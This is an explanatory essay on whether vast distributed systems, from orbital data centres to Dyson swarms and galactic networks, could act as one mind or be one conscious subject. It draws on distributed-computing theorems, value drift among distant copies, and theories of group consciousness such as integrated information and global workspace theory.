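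Cooling in space, which supporters of orbital data centres sometimes describe as free, needs no water but does need radiators. These are among the heaviest parts of Google's satellite. At 300 kelvins, one side of a perfect radiator emits about 460 watts per square metre. To cool a data centre that used a gigawatt, rockets would have to lift about one square kilometre of panels radiating from both sides, even without counting the heat the panels absorb from the Sun and the Earth.

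Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them. Its longer-term idea is a compact group of satellites connected by lasers. Chips that train one model together usually exchange huge updates over short cables, which satellites can't use. The satellites have to fly close together because a laser link's capacity depends on how much power reaches the receiver. The beam spreads out as it travels, so halving the distance lets the receiver catch up to four times as much power. Flying close together also shortens the delay, but the delay is already tiny over such distances, and capacity is the harder problem. Google has not said when, or whether, it will build a working system.

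On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's proposal for up to a million satellites that would process data in orbit. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the company has until November 2033 to put the first one into orbit and until November 2040 to complete the network. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) calls the network Starmind and describes satellites 70 to 75 metres long at heights of 500 to 1,002 kilometres.

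Despite its name, Starmind is a plan for data centres that serve customers on Earth, and the approval does not require the satellites to work as one system. Even the highest of these orbits is low enough that signal delay would not stop the satellites from running a single mind at human speed. Links, heat and software would be bigger obstacles.

Nachtrieb and Smith say that SpaceX, in its application, cited progress toward a Kardashev Type II civilisation, one that uses the entire output of its star. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced the term in 1964. If each of the million satellites used 100 kilowatts, a figure chosen only for illustration, together they would use 100 gigawatts, or about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output.

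## How a mind could hold together across great distances

A swarm with plenty of power and good links could still end up as thousands of separate minds. Whether it stays one coherent mind depends on what its parts have in common. Parts share state if they have the same up-to-date information and plans, as two cash machines do when both show a customer's new balance after a withdrawal. They share goals if they are trying to bring about the same thing. Parts can share goals without sharing state, as when two doctors in different countries both want their patients to live but may know nothing about each other's patients.

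When the parts of a mind are far apart, communication delays are always a problem for shared state, but they are a problem for shared goals only if the goals can change. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) gives the example of an online service that returns π to 100 decimal places. Its computers never need to communicate with one another, because the answer never changes. A bank balance does change, so every machine that shows it must be updated after each withdrawal. A permanent goal would be like π, since each part of the mind could keep its own copy and never check it against the others.

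### Coherent or incoherent, engineered or emergent

Curtis and colleagues sort Dyson Minds by coherence and by origin. An incoherent mind, unlike a coherent one, is like an ecosystem. Its many groups of computers, perhaps with separate cultures, cooperate or compete and share little except basic rules for exchanging messages. Either kind of mind could be engineered by a civilisation or emerge from independent machines without an overall plan. An engineered mind might inherit its builders' aims, while an emergent one would have its own.

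How a mind originates doesn't determine whether it stays coherent. An engineered mind could break up, and an emergent one would need some coordination just to survive. Curtis and colleagues cite calculations that a swarm with nothing steering it could destroy itself in a chain of collisions within a few orbits. But avoiding collisions requires very little coherence. Parts of a swarm could coordinate their movements and still compete, as rival airlines do when they share air traffic control.

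Full coherence would be hard to achieve even by design, because builders would have to assemble a large swarm piece by piece over tens of thousands of years and keep the same purpose throughout.

Even so, Curtis and colleagues suggest that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, provided that its design can adapt to ever longer delays. The suggestion depends nearly entirely on that condition. Considering the possible adaptations makes it more informative, because each has drawbacks.

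### Fast layers under slow ones

Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away before they feel any pain, because the spinal cord reacts without waiting for the brain. Sandberg describes a similar division within the brain, where low-level systems handle most perception and action, and slower high-level systems intervene when needed. People often feel that they consciously initiated actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them. He conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger than ours, and that its top layer would feel as if it were acting in real time, however slow it was.

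Curtis and colleagues imagine the same arrangement in a Dyson swarm. Fast controllers would sit beside the collectors and radiators, a few coordinators would manage each ring of the swarm, and a single global layer would coordinate the rings. Over time, the slower layers would set the goals and incentives of the faster ones.

Such a mind would not need many layers. In the brain, the slowest processes take a few hundred times as long as the fastest. In a swarm one parsec in radius, a signal takes 3.3 years, or about 100 billion milliseconds, to travel from centre to edge. If the fastest layer takes a step every millisecond and each layer is 100 times slower than the one below, five or six more layers, about as many as the ranks in a large company, are enough to reach that timescale.

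This layering weakens central control, because the fastest layer takes 100 billion steps while one instruction travels from the centre of that swarm to its edge. Sandberg's comparison shows that a slow top layer can feel in charge, but people habitually take credit for what their reflexes did, so that feeling is poor evidence of actual control.

### Merging, specialising and predicting

The workshop's other main recommendation was to work locally and merge rarely, which suits problems that many groups can work on separately. Curtis and colleagues give the example of evolutionary algorithms, programs that try many solutions, keep the best and combine them to make new ones. Each region of a swarm could run its own trials and swap results when its orbit brought it close to another region. If one region failed, the rest would carry on, and different regions would produce different ideas. However,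 a region might spend a thousand years on a problem that another had already solved.

Orbits also separate parts that need to work together, because inner rings go round faster than outer ones. Curtis and colleagues suggest having each machine pass its data to the one behind it in the ring, so that the data stays in a fixed place while the machines move. Related data would then stay together, but the constant transmission and error correction would use a significant share of the swarm's power.

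Specialisation further reduces the need to communicate. In a mixture of experts, a design that many language models use, a gate sends each piece of work to the modules that suit it best. A swarm could have modules for physics, repairs or navigation that worked alone for long periods and exchanged only summaries. However, the modules may grow into separate minds, and Curtis and colleagues accept that this design is not ideal for anyone who wants a single coherent mind.

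Copies of a mind can sometimes coordinate without any messages. A couple who lose each other in a crowd may both go back to the car, because each can guess what the other will do. Two copies of the same program can predict each other much more accurately, since each knows exactly how the other works. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi (2023) considers an agent that places copies of itself far away in advance and uses such predictions to communicate with them.

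Prediction works only as long as each copy knows what the others have seen. If a comet knocks out a distant copy's power station, the others will go on predicting its behavior as if it still had power until they learn of the impact. Exact prediction also takes a lot of computation, because the surest way to find out what a program will do is to run it. A copy that fully simulated nine others would have to do the computation of all ten.

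### Slowing the whole mind down

Sandberg notes that the simplest way for a large mind to keep its parts synchronized is to think more slowly. If each step takes as long as a signal needs to cross the system, no part works from information more than one step old.

In a galaxy 100,000 light years across, one step would then take 100,000 years. Ten billion years would be enough for 10,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 100,000 steps. If each step is equivalent to a tenth of a second of human thought, that comes to 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Smaller minds do much better:

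| Mind | Length of one step | Steps in ten billion years | Equivalent human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 300 trillion | 1 million years |
| Swarm one parsec in radius | 6.5 years | 1.5 billion | 5 years |
| Whole galaxy | 100,000 years | 100,000 | 2.8 hours |

The comparison with human thought may underrate the galactic mind, because each of its steps could include an immense amount of local work. A hundred thousand rounds of discussion among billions of brilliant local minds might produce a great deal. But if those local minds do the thinking between rounds, the design is a layered mind rather than a slowed one.

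The galactic mind would have to be layered in any case. Curtis and colleagues estimate that near a bright black hole, radiation and fast-moving gas could completely erode unrepaired panels in less than a million years. The galactic mind would complete fewer than ten steps in that time, so a faster layer would have to maintain the hardware.

### Slowing time itself

People can't slow down their own clocks, but relativity has the same effect on a ship travelling close to the speed of light. Time aboard passes more slowly by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. Anyone who visited a distant star this way would normally come home to find everyone they knew long dead. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) proposes that the whole civilisation should travel fast, so that everybody ages together.

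Their first design puts the ships in orbit around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, very close to the distance at which light can circle the hole. Time on board would run about 100 times slower than it does far away, so a 200-year round trip to a nearby star would take about two years by the clocks of those who stayed in orbit. Around a million stars are within range. The orbit is unstable, so the ships would have to correct their course constantly. By Reiss and Feng's formula, they would have to stay within about 2,000 kilometres of the distance at which light circles, on an orbit 19 million kilometres from the centre. Much closer to the hole, the difference in gravity between a passenger's head and feet would become uncomfortable.

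The second design spans the galaxy. Ships accelerate at about Earth's gravity for ten years of ship time, until their clocks run 10,000 times slower than normal, and then brake for another ten. Each trip covers about 20,000 light years. The ships follow a timetable so that several meet at once, with everyone on board having aged equally, and people can change ships and see old friends. Crossing the galaxy takes a century of ship time. A ship with the mass of a small asteroid would need about 3 × 10²² watts at its peak, so the Sun's whole output could power more than 10,000 of them.

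Reiss and Feng also imagine a permanent track, a ring of several hundred thousand black holes whose gravity would bend the ships' path into a loop around the galaxy. Moving the black holes into place would take about two million years, but only 200 years would pass on ships whose clocks ran 10,000 times slower. The shorter time aboard would make it much easier to keep a single purpose throughout the project.

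These designs might hold a civilisation together, but they would do little for a single mind. On a trip of 20,000 light years, 20 years pass on board while about 20,000 pass outside, so time on the ship runs 1,000 times slower on average. A signal takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, which at that rate would be a century on board, and a mind that thought at human speed would wait 30 billion tenths of a second for it. A computer could shorten the wait by the same factor without travelling, by running 1,000 times slower.

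Slow time also has dangers that Reiss and Feng take seriously. If a ship's clocks ran 10,000 times slow because of its speed, hitting a 100-kilogram object would release about as much energy as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. One year on board would be 10,000 years outside, long enough for hunter-gatherers to become a society that launches space probes, so a new enemy could arise with very little warning. A mind that slowed its clock without travelling fast would avoid the high-speed collisions, but it would be just as vulnerable to a surprise enemy.

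### Would a compact rival win?

In a paper he first published in Japanese in 2018, Takahashi argues that faster rivals are a general danger. He asks whether a single superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and concludes that distance makes this much harder.

When agents with roughly equal resources compete, the one that can predict the others' actions tends to win. A spread-out agent has to predict further ahead because messages between its parts take longer. If it needs 17 minutes to consult all its parts and a compact rival makes one move a second, it would have to foresee about 1,000 of the rival's moves.

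Extra computing power does little to make up for lost speed, because many prediction problems get exponentially harder with size. If each further move of foresight takes ten times as much computing, a mind with a million times its rival's power can see only six moves further. An agent that spreads out to collect more computers therefore gains little and reacts more slowly. Takahashi doubts that copies would solve the problem, because to act as one agent they would have to exchange messages to agree on what is happening. He expects that if a computer network ever became a mind, its slow reactions would severely limit its power over events. It would probably be one member of an ecosystem of agents.

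This argument is strong against a large mind that insists on consulting all its parts, but weaker against a layered one. A government may take months to pass a law, but it can still deal with burglars because local police can respond in minutes. Takahashi could answer that the police are then acting for themselves, and that the rest of the state contributes nothing in time. But the state trained and equipped them, decided what they should protect, and will still exist after the burglary.

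The argument also assumes that the rivals have similar amounts of matter and energy, and that speed decides the contest. If they are competing for a star that takes 50,000 years to reach, a lead of a few minutes is worthless. Takahashi accepts that an agent could get ahead by luck and make its lead permanent before the others caught up. So compact minds would probably win quick fights, but a large mind with capable local units might be very hard to remove from a place it reached first.

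### What two planets can agree on

Takahashi supports his point about copies with two results from computer science. The first is the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Gilbert and Lynch later proved. The letters stand for three properties:

- Consistency: the system always answers as if it were one computer with one up-to-date record.
- Availability: every request eventually gets an answer.
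- Partition tolerance: the system keeps these promises even when messages between its parts get lost.

According to the theorem, no system can guarantee all three. Suppose a mind has one computer on Earth and one on Mars, and both hold a record of where its only spare reactor should go. The link fails, as it does for about two weeks every two years when the Sun comes between the planets. During the break, the Earth computer changes the record to either "Moon" or "Ceres". Then a machine on Mars queries the Mars computer for the reactor's destination.

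The Mars computer has the same information whichever destination Earth chose. If it answers, it may be wrong, which breaks consistency. If it waits for the link to come back, it may wait forever, which breaks availability. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the missing fact is on another planet. This is nearly all of the proof that Gilbert and Lynch sketch.

Unlike a broken link, a link with a long but predictable delay still lets a computer on Mars get correct answers from Earth. If light takes at most 24 minutes to arrive, the computer can have its answer within 48 minutes. But Gilbert and Lynch point out that in practice a message that comes late enough might as well be lost. If the computer needs an answer in five minutes, it has to use old information or do without, even when the link works perfectly.

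The second result is about reaching a joint decision. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson assumed that every message eventually arrives, but that delays have no limit and the computers share no clock. They proved that if even one computer might stop without warning, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others ever agree. Computer scientists call this the FLP theorem, after the three surnames.

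Suppose computers on Earth and Mars have to decide together whether to launch a probe. The Earth computer sends a yes vote and gets no reply. If it goes ahead alone, the two may end up with different decisions, because the Mars computer may only be slow and about to settle on no. If it waits and the Mars computer has failed, it will wait for ever. Adding more computers doesn't remove the problem. The proof shows that there is always a starting position that leaves both decisions possible, and that an unlucky enough order of messages can keep both possible indefinitely.

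Neither theorem rules out a mind on two planets. Fischer and colleagues said that their result did not make the problem unsolvable in practice. One remedy is a randomised procedure that reaches a decision with probability 1 but has no fixed deadline. Another is to have synchronised clocks and a known limit on delays. Gilbert and Lynch explain that the computers can then agree in f + 1 rounds of messages, where f is the number of computers that may crash. This remedy suits space fairly well, because the travel time of light between planets is easy to calculate. With a 24-minute delay, computers on Earth and Mars could agree in two rounds, or 48 minutes, even if one of them crashed. Across the galaxy, two rounds would take 200,000 years, and a network that had to survive ten crashes would need 11 rounds, or 1.1 million years.

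A mind can also do much of its work without perfect agreement among its parts. Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline booking system that can safely use slightly old data while a plane is mostly empty, and needs fresher data only as the last seats sell. They also describe systems that require closer agreement for some tasks than for others, so an online shop may occasionally lose an item from a shopping cart but never gets a payment wrong. Similarly, the Mars computer could control its own airlocks and consult Earth only about things they share, such as the spare reactor. The parts could also form a hierarchy, with close agreement among neighbours and looser agreement at higher levels.

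Takahashi concedes that waiting long enough often gets round both theorems. He argues that they limit how fast a scattered system can guarantee a response. He is right, but they add less to his argument than he suggests, because the speed of light already limits this. The theorems are more useful as a guide to designing a large mind, whose distant parts should rarely need the same up-to-date information.

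### Would distant copies keep the same values?

Both theorems are about information that changes. If a mind's goals never changed, its copies could agree on them forever without exchanging messages. No AI system has run long enough to show whether its copies would still have the same goals after thousands of years, so both sides rely on general arguments.

One reason to expect stable values is that computers can store them very accurately. Suppose a mind keeps three copies of a file that describes its goals, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of damage in any year. If the mind compares the copies every year and repairs any that differs from the other two, it loses the original only when at least two are damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion each year, or 0.3 per cent over a billion years, and more copies would make it smaller. A mind also has a motive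 to protect its goals. A mind that wants to preserve forests can foresee that there will be fewer forests if it stops wanting to, so it will try to keep that goal.

Copies of a mind could store their goals in identical files and still come to interpret them differently. Christian churches have copied more or less the same scriptures for many centuries and still split over how to read them. Suppose every copy of a mind has the goal "protect life", and one of them finds crystals that grow and reproduce. After long study, it may decide that the crystals are alive, while a copy at another star decides that similar ones are not. Both files are intact, and each copy thinks it is following the original goal.

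Selection could then enlarge small differences. Curtis and colleagues note that distant regions of a Dyson Mind would evolve under different conditions, which they consider an advantage because it produces a variety of solutions. But the regions' goals could diverge in the same way. If one line of copies cares slightly more about expansion and grows 1 per cent more than another every thousand years, it will outnumber the other by about 20,000 to one after a million years. Selection could not act on perfect copies, so the disagreement is over whether small differences would ever arise. They almost certainly would in a mind that learns from its surroundings. A mind might avoid them if it stopped learning, but it would become easy to outwit.

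Copies of a mind could keep their values from drifting apart if they corrected one another faster than they changed. This seems quite achievable around a single star, where messages take minutes and the copies could compare their decisions every day and discuss any difference while it was still small. It seems very doubtful across the galaxy, because a correction would arrive 100,000 years late, and the copy that received it might well conclude that the sender was the one with outdated values.

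### One mind, or many with one purpose

If the copies do keep the same goals but are too far apart to share much current information, they could still reasonably be called one mind. The human brain doesn't keep all its parts fully informed either. An outsider who knew the copies' goals could predict roughly how any of them would behave, and would get the same treatment from each. The copies would not need to bargain over what to aim for, and if one died, another could take over its work.

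Sharing goals does not make separate minds into one. Thousands of doctors who all want to end malaria are still separate minds, and they would be even if they agreed about everything else. Parts with the same goals can also get in each other's way. One copy might dim a star to save its fuel just as another sent out ships that relied on the star's light. Both would regret the result, but neither would learn what the other was doing in time to prevent it.

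A better test is whether something one part learns can change what the others do in time to matter. Curtis and colleagues mention a Dyson Mind that wants to stay hidden while one of its subsystems chooses to broadcast its location. If the rest of the mind can find out and stop the subsystem before it transmits, the mind is acting as one agent. If the news has to cross the galaxy at the speed of light, the broadcast travels just as fast, and anyone listening near the far side will hear it as soon as the mind's own parts there do.

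By this test, the same system can be one agent in some matters and many in others. (Whether it has one experience is a separate question.) A galactic federation might act as one agent in a project to rearrange the stars over 100 million years, because messages could cross the galaxy 1,000 times before the work was finished. In a crisis that lasted a century, each part could count only on help from within 50 light years, because the call for help and the reply would both have to arrive within that century.

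## Whether a vast network could be one conscious subject

A galactic federation could act as one agent without being conscious. Philosophers usually call a thing conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be it. Presumably there is something it is like to be a bat, but not a chair. Nobody can directly observe whether a planet is conscious, so philosophers work out what theories developed for people and animals imply for groups.

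### A nation that acts out a brain

Most hopes for a conscious network rest on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. On this view the material doesn't matter, so a network of chips or a crowd could be in pain.

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an extract from a longer paper, objected that functionalism attributes minds to too many things. He imagined a body like yours with a hollow head. Nerves from the eyes and ears switch on lights inside it, and buttons there work the muscles. A team of little men watches the lights. When the card on the wall reads "G" and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". That is his only task, and the others have equally simple ones. Together they carry out the same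 rules that describe your mind, so the body behaves as you would.

Block then replaced the little men with the billion people of China. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the current letter where everyone can see it, and the radios control an artificial body for an hour. If functionalism is true, anyone who steps on the body's foot during that hour causes pain to the whole system but not to any single citizen. Block thought it very doubtful that the system would feel anything. His example is meant to shift the burden of proof to functionalists, whose conclusion looks absurd, but it doesn't prove that no nation could be conscious.

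One reply is that a lump of grey tissue looks no more capable of pain than a crowd does. Block raised this himself and answered that we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about crowds. He added that the system's designers built it to imitate us, which explains its screams without assuming that it feels pain. The point about imitation has less force against a network that nobody designed to resemble a person. If the internet had begun to report pain in 1995, imitation would not have been the obvious explanation, but it would be now because the language models connected to it learned to write from people.

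*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked Block's numbers. They argued that a system as complex as a mind would need far more than a billion people, at minimum a 1 followed by 30 million zeros. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about it are weak evidence. But a crowd in which each person played one neuron would need only about 100 billion people. People react about a hundred times more slowly than neurons fire, so an hour of thought would take this crowd more than four days.

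### Why the United States might be conscious

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, defended the kind of conclusion that Block found absurd, and applied it to a real country. He argued that the United States probably has a stream of experience over and above those of its citizens. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. (This is materialism.)
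2. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't take much intelligence.
3. Aliens that behaved much like us would be conscious even if their bodies worked quite differently.
4. Some of those aliens could have minds whose parts lie far apart, or whose parts are themselves animals.
5. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists think make brains special, at least as much as a rabbit does.
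6. The United States is therefore probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the fourth step with two invented species. One, the supersquid of Sirius, has most of its brain in its thousand tentacles, and its nerves carry light. It can detach the tentacles and send them across the sea while they keep exchanging signals, so its thinking hardly changes. Supersquids write eloquently about their own experiences. If a supersquid is conscious with its tentacles attached, it is hard to say why it would stop being conscious when they detach.

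The imaginary antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads make friends, hold public office and enjoy Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who he was. The main difference between them and us is that they think about ten times more slowly.

For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares the number of connections in a brain and in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, which gives 3 × 10¹⁶ cells, counting one eye per person. If one part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is again 10¹⁴. This count is generous, because a person who looks at a painted wall may count as receiving information from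 the painter. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough for consciousness, since nobody thinks a huge download is conscious.

He puts more weight on behaviour. The country's army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them, its census counts its own members, and its diplomats announce what it wants. When attackers struck New York in 2001, the country responded at many levels at once. He doubts that this behaviour requires less information or coordination than a hamster has.

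The argument is weaker for the whole planet. Schwitzgebel notes that the United States does many things as a unit, but that humanity may not. The agreement to phase out CFCs is one of the few examples of humanity acting together, and humanity has no neighbours to threaten or make peace with.

A materialist could escape the conclusion by claiming that nobody is conscious, that only language users are, or that only things with neurons are. Schwitzgebel thinks none of these options is acceptable. The first contradicts the obvious fact that people are conscious. The second excludes dogs and babies, and may not even exclude the United States, since it issues statements. The third would make us oddly special in a universe that may contain many kinds of intelligent life.

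Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious or only that theories of mind can't be trusted on such strange cases. The second, more cautious conclusion is easier to accept. A list of features such as "self-monitoring" and "goal-directed" is easy to match, as is Heylighen's table of society's organs, and a match doesn't establish that those features are enough for experience.

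### Conscious parts, slow signals and clever members

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that nothing capable of pain can have parts that are separately capable of pain. His only stated reason was to exclude swarms of bees. Block, who also doubted that crowds could be conscious, gave a good counterexample. If tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and each took over the job of a neuron, you would talk and act exactly as before, but by Putnam's rule you would no longer be conscious.

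Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defended a subtler rule against nested minds. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the rule might not exclude real groups and that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on the internal structure of its members. He added that the rule looks ad hoc, which is a fair objection to any rule whose only support is the conclusion it protects.

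Another objection is that groups are too slow to be conscious. Andy Clark, who thinks a notebook can be part of a mind, doubts that experience extends beyond the brain so easily. He has argued that experience may need large groups of neurons to fire in sync, perhaps to within a millisecond. If all minds needed this, signal delay would limit a conscious subject to a width of about 300 kilometres.

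In reply, Schwitzgebel imagines planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours. If they behaved as we do, only more slowly, the speed of our own brains would not be a good enough reason to deny that they have experiences. Synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness in any case, because people lose consciousness during epileptic seizures in which their neurons fire intensely and in step. It may still be necessary, but we have no slow mind with which to test this.

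David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a nation's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its members and only slightly from the connections between them. Similarly, if two people steered a mammoth from inside its hump, talking constantly, any cleverness it showed would be theirs. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two do, and that brains also leave much of their work to subsystems. A rabbit's visual system, for instance, may spot a snake and pass the result on.

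Chalmers's suggestion is probably the hardest to answer for groups that exist now. Unlike a neuron taken out of a brain, which understands nothing, a diplomat away from work still understands the policy. A market price is a better case for the group because it can reflect facts that no one person knows. The objection would apply to a global brain made of people and capable AI systems, but not to one made of very simple chips.

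Fred Dretske objected that a nation's statements have meaning only because people give it to them, just as a column of mercury is a thermometer only because people use it as one. Schwitzgebel answers that the citizens are parts of the nation, not outside users of it. Daniel Dennett thought that calling a nation conscious was misleading because it encourages people to imagine something too much like a person. Schwitzgebel partly agrees, saying that nobody should claim to know what it feels like for a nation to enforce an embargo.

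### Integrated information and the exclusion rule

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from experience and describes what a physical thing would have to be like to have it. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) hold that every experience exists for itself, is specific, forms a whole, has definite borders and has a structure. For a physical system, forming a whole means that any way of cutting it into parts would lose some of the effect it has on itself. Integrated information measures that loss.

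List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, explains a simple version of the measure. One divides the system into two groups, A and B, holds A's present state fixed, sets B's at random, and measures how uncertain A's next state becomes. One then repeats this with the groups swapped and adds the two results. The system's score comes from its weakest division, after an adjustment for the size of the groups.

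Two switches can be wired so that each copies the other. If the first is fixed and the second is random, the first switch's next state is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The other direction also gives 1 bit, so the pair scores 2. If two such pairs have no link between them, dividing one pair from the other loses nothing, so the four switches together score 0.

Suppose faint links between the pairs raise the score of the four to 0.1. There are now three candidates for consciousness: the two pairs and the foursome, which overlaps both. When candidates overlap, Tononi's exclusion postulate allows only the one with the most integrated information to be conscious. Each pair scores 2, so each has its own tiny experience and the foursome has none. If an engineer strengthened the links until the foursome scored higher than either pair, the foursome would replace the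 pairs as the conscious subject. Current versions of the theory use more complicated measures but apply the same rule.

The exclusion postulate is a later addition to integrated information theory (IIT). *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that early versions of IIT let conscious systems overlap, and that the postulate doesn't settle what happens when two levels tie for the most integrated information.

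IIT has some experimental support. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the response is varied and widespread in conscious people, but local and uniform in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) consider these results encouraging, but point out that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably rival theories, fit them equally well.

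### What IIT implies for networks

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives little support to the idea that the internet is conscious. Tononi and Boly argue that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they did everything we do, because experience depends on physical circuits, not software. Counting people as part of the network doesn't strengthen the case, since each person's brain is almost certainly more integrated than the network. List gives three reasons to expect groups to have low integrated information: their departments work largely on their own, a board would still function fairly sensibly if a random process replaced some of its members, and most of the thinking takes place inside people's heads.

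*Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) applied a measure of this kind to the internet and found that its score was rising. Under the exclusion rule, the internet could not be conscious until its score exceeded those of the brains connected to it. The paper suggests exploring a version of the theory that weakens or drops the rule.

Integrated information theory (IIT) predicts that if a surgeon gradually weakened the roughly 200 million nerve fibres joining the two halves of a human brain, one experience would suddenly become two. By the same reasoning, if two people's brains were joined by more and more artificial fibres, they would at some point become one subject, and the original two would cease to exist. Under IIT, people who joined a planetary mind in this way would therefore not be there to experience it.

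Schwitzgebel thinks this counts against the theory. He imagines an election with so many ballot measures that one more postal vote would make the electorate more integrated than a voter's brain. According to the theory, that vote would make every voter unconscious, although they would all go on talking as before. Defenders can reply that cutting the fibres between the halves of the brain does seem to divide experience. But careful tests can reveal the change in those patients, while nothing the voters did would show that they had lost consciousness.

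In a galactic network, the parts think far faster than the whole. A local mind at human speed has trillions of moments of thought while one signal crosses the galaxy. Cutting its links to distant stars would almost never change what it did from one moment to the next, so the whole has practically no integration on that timescale. IIT uses whichever timescale gives the highest integration, including longer ones. But even after 100,000 years of thinking, a local mind's state would depend much more on its own history than on one message from the far side. The local minds would therefore be more integrated than the galaxy, and under IIT the galaxy as a whole would not be conscious.

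Distance itself does not prevent a network from being one subject. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, gave a computer-checked proof that some very simple systems can be arbitrarily large and still be one subject under IIT. These systems are rings of switches in which, at each step, a switch turns on if an odd number of switches are on among itself and its next two neighbours. If a ring has at least eight switches and the number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring is more integrated than any of its parts.

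IIT's measure for the amount of consciousness, Φ, also grows extremely fast in these rings. When all the switches are on, Φ is at least 26 million for 20 switches and more than 10⁴⁶ for 40. The calculation doesn't include distance, so 40 switches at 40 different stars, updating once every 100,000 years, would get the same score as 40 on a desk, provided that nothing smaller or faster inside them scored higher. Under IIT, a galaxy-wide network of simple switches is therefore a better candidate for a single mind than one made up of highly intelligent beings.

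### The case against IIT

Many people would take the ring as a reason to reject the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already described a system that does only routine arithmetic and shows no sign of intelligence, yet has a very high Φ. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) hold in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that the theory's conditions are sufficient for consciousness, so its defenders can't exclude the ring for being too simple. They can reply that intuition is a poor guide to strange systems, as functionalists do to Block.

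Barrett and colleagues are more sympathetic to IIT, but they say that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. Its value depends on how researchers divide matter into units, how long a time step they choose, and what they count as a unit's state. Experiments have measured only stand-ins for Φ. They add that IIT would need a new formulation to fit modern physics, which describes the world as continuous fields instead of separate units.

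The exclusion rule is also disputed. Tononi and Boly say that anyone can verify by introspection that experience has definite borders. Barrett and colleagues find the rule reasonable but not obvious from introspection. This disagreement matters for a global brain because I can notice that my experience leaves out what is behind my head, but I could not notice whether a larger subject overlapped with me.

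Tononi also defends the exclusion rule by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more things than necessary. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is unnecessary once someone has accepted the proton and the electron. Much of the theory's case against group minds depends on the exclusion rule, which is one of the least secure parts of the theory.

List thinks low integration is enough to cast doubt on group consciousness, even without the rule. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that he dismisses the possibility too quickly, because groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their experience would probably differ a lot from their members'. List's claim is about typical existing groups, and he allows that a science-fiction group might be more integrated, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

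### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a different account, global workspace theory. The brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. They share a small, fleeting memory, the workspace, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them. Suppose a driver is thinking about dinner when a child runs into the road. The sight of the child replaces the thought of dinner in the workspace, and the processors for speech, memory and movement can all use it at once. According to the theory, this availability makes the driver conscious of the child.

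Physical wiring matters only if it affects how information spreads, and nothing in the theory prevents one workspace from containing others. The same cases therefore come out differently:

| System | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Today's internet | not conscious, because the people connected to it are more integrated | probably not, because it has no single shared workspace |
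| People wired tightly together | one subject if the links are strong enough, and no separate people | one subject if they share a workspace, perhaps with the people still conscious |
| A galaxy of fast local minds | many subjects, but no galactic one | a galactic subject is possible in principle |
| A ring of 40 switches | one subject | not conscious |

A workspace has to make one thing available to nearly every part of a system at once. The internet can send anything to anyone, but on most days billions of people look at different pages. The world comes closest to a workspace when one of a few events, such as the attacks of September 2001, takes over the news almost everywhere. That shared attention doesn't last long, and countries mostly respond separately.

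A galactic workspace would need up to 100,000 years to broadcast one item to every part. That could still be useful to a slow top layer that rearranged stars, and workspace theory, as a claim about function, sets no speed limit. But the evidence for the theory comes from brains, where the broadcast happens within a second or so, and applying it to a galaxy is a very large extrapolation.

Chalmers objects that global workspace theory does not explain why anyone experiences the information in a workspace. At most, it implies that people experience the information because it is widely available. If he is right, researchers could find a workspace in a planetary network that fits the theory perfectly and still not know whether the network was a conscious subject.

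### Groups that act but do not feel

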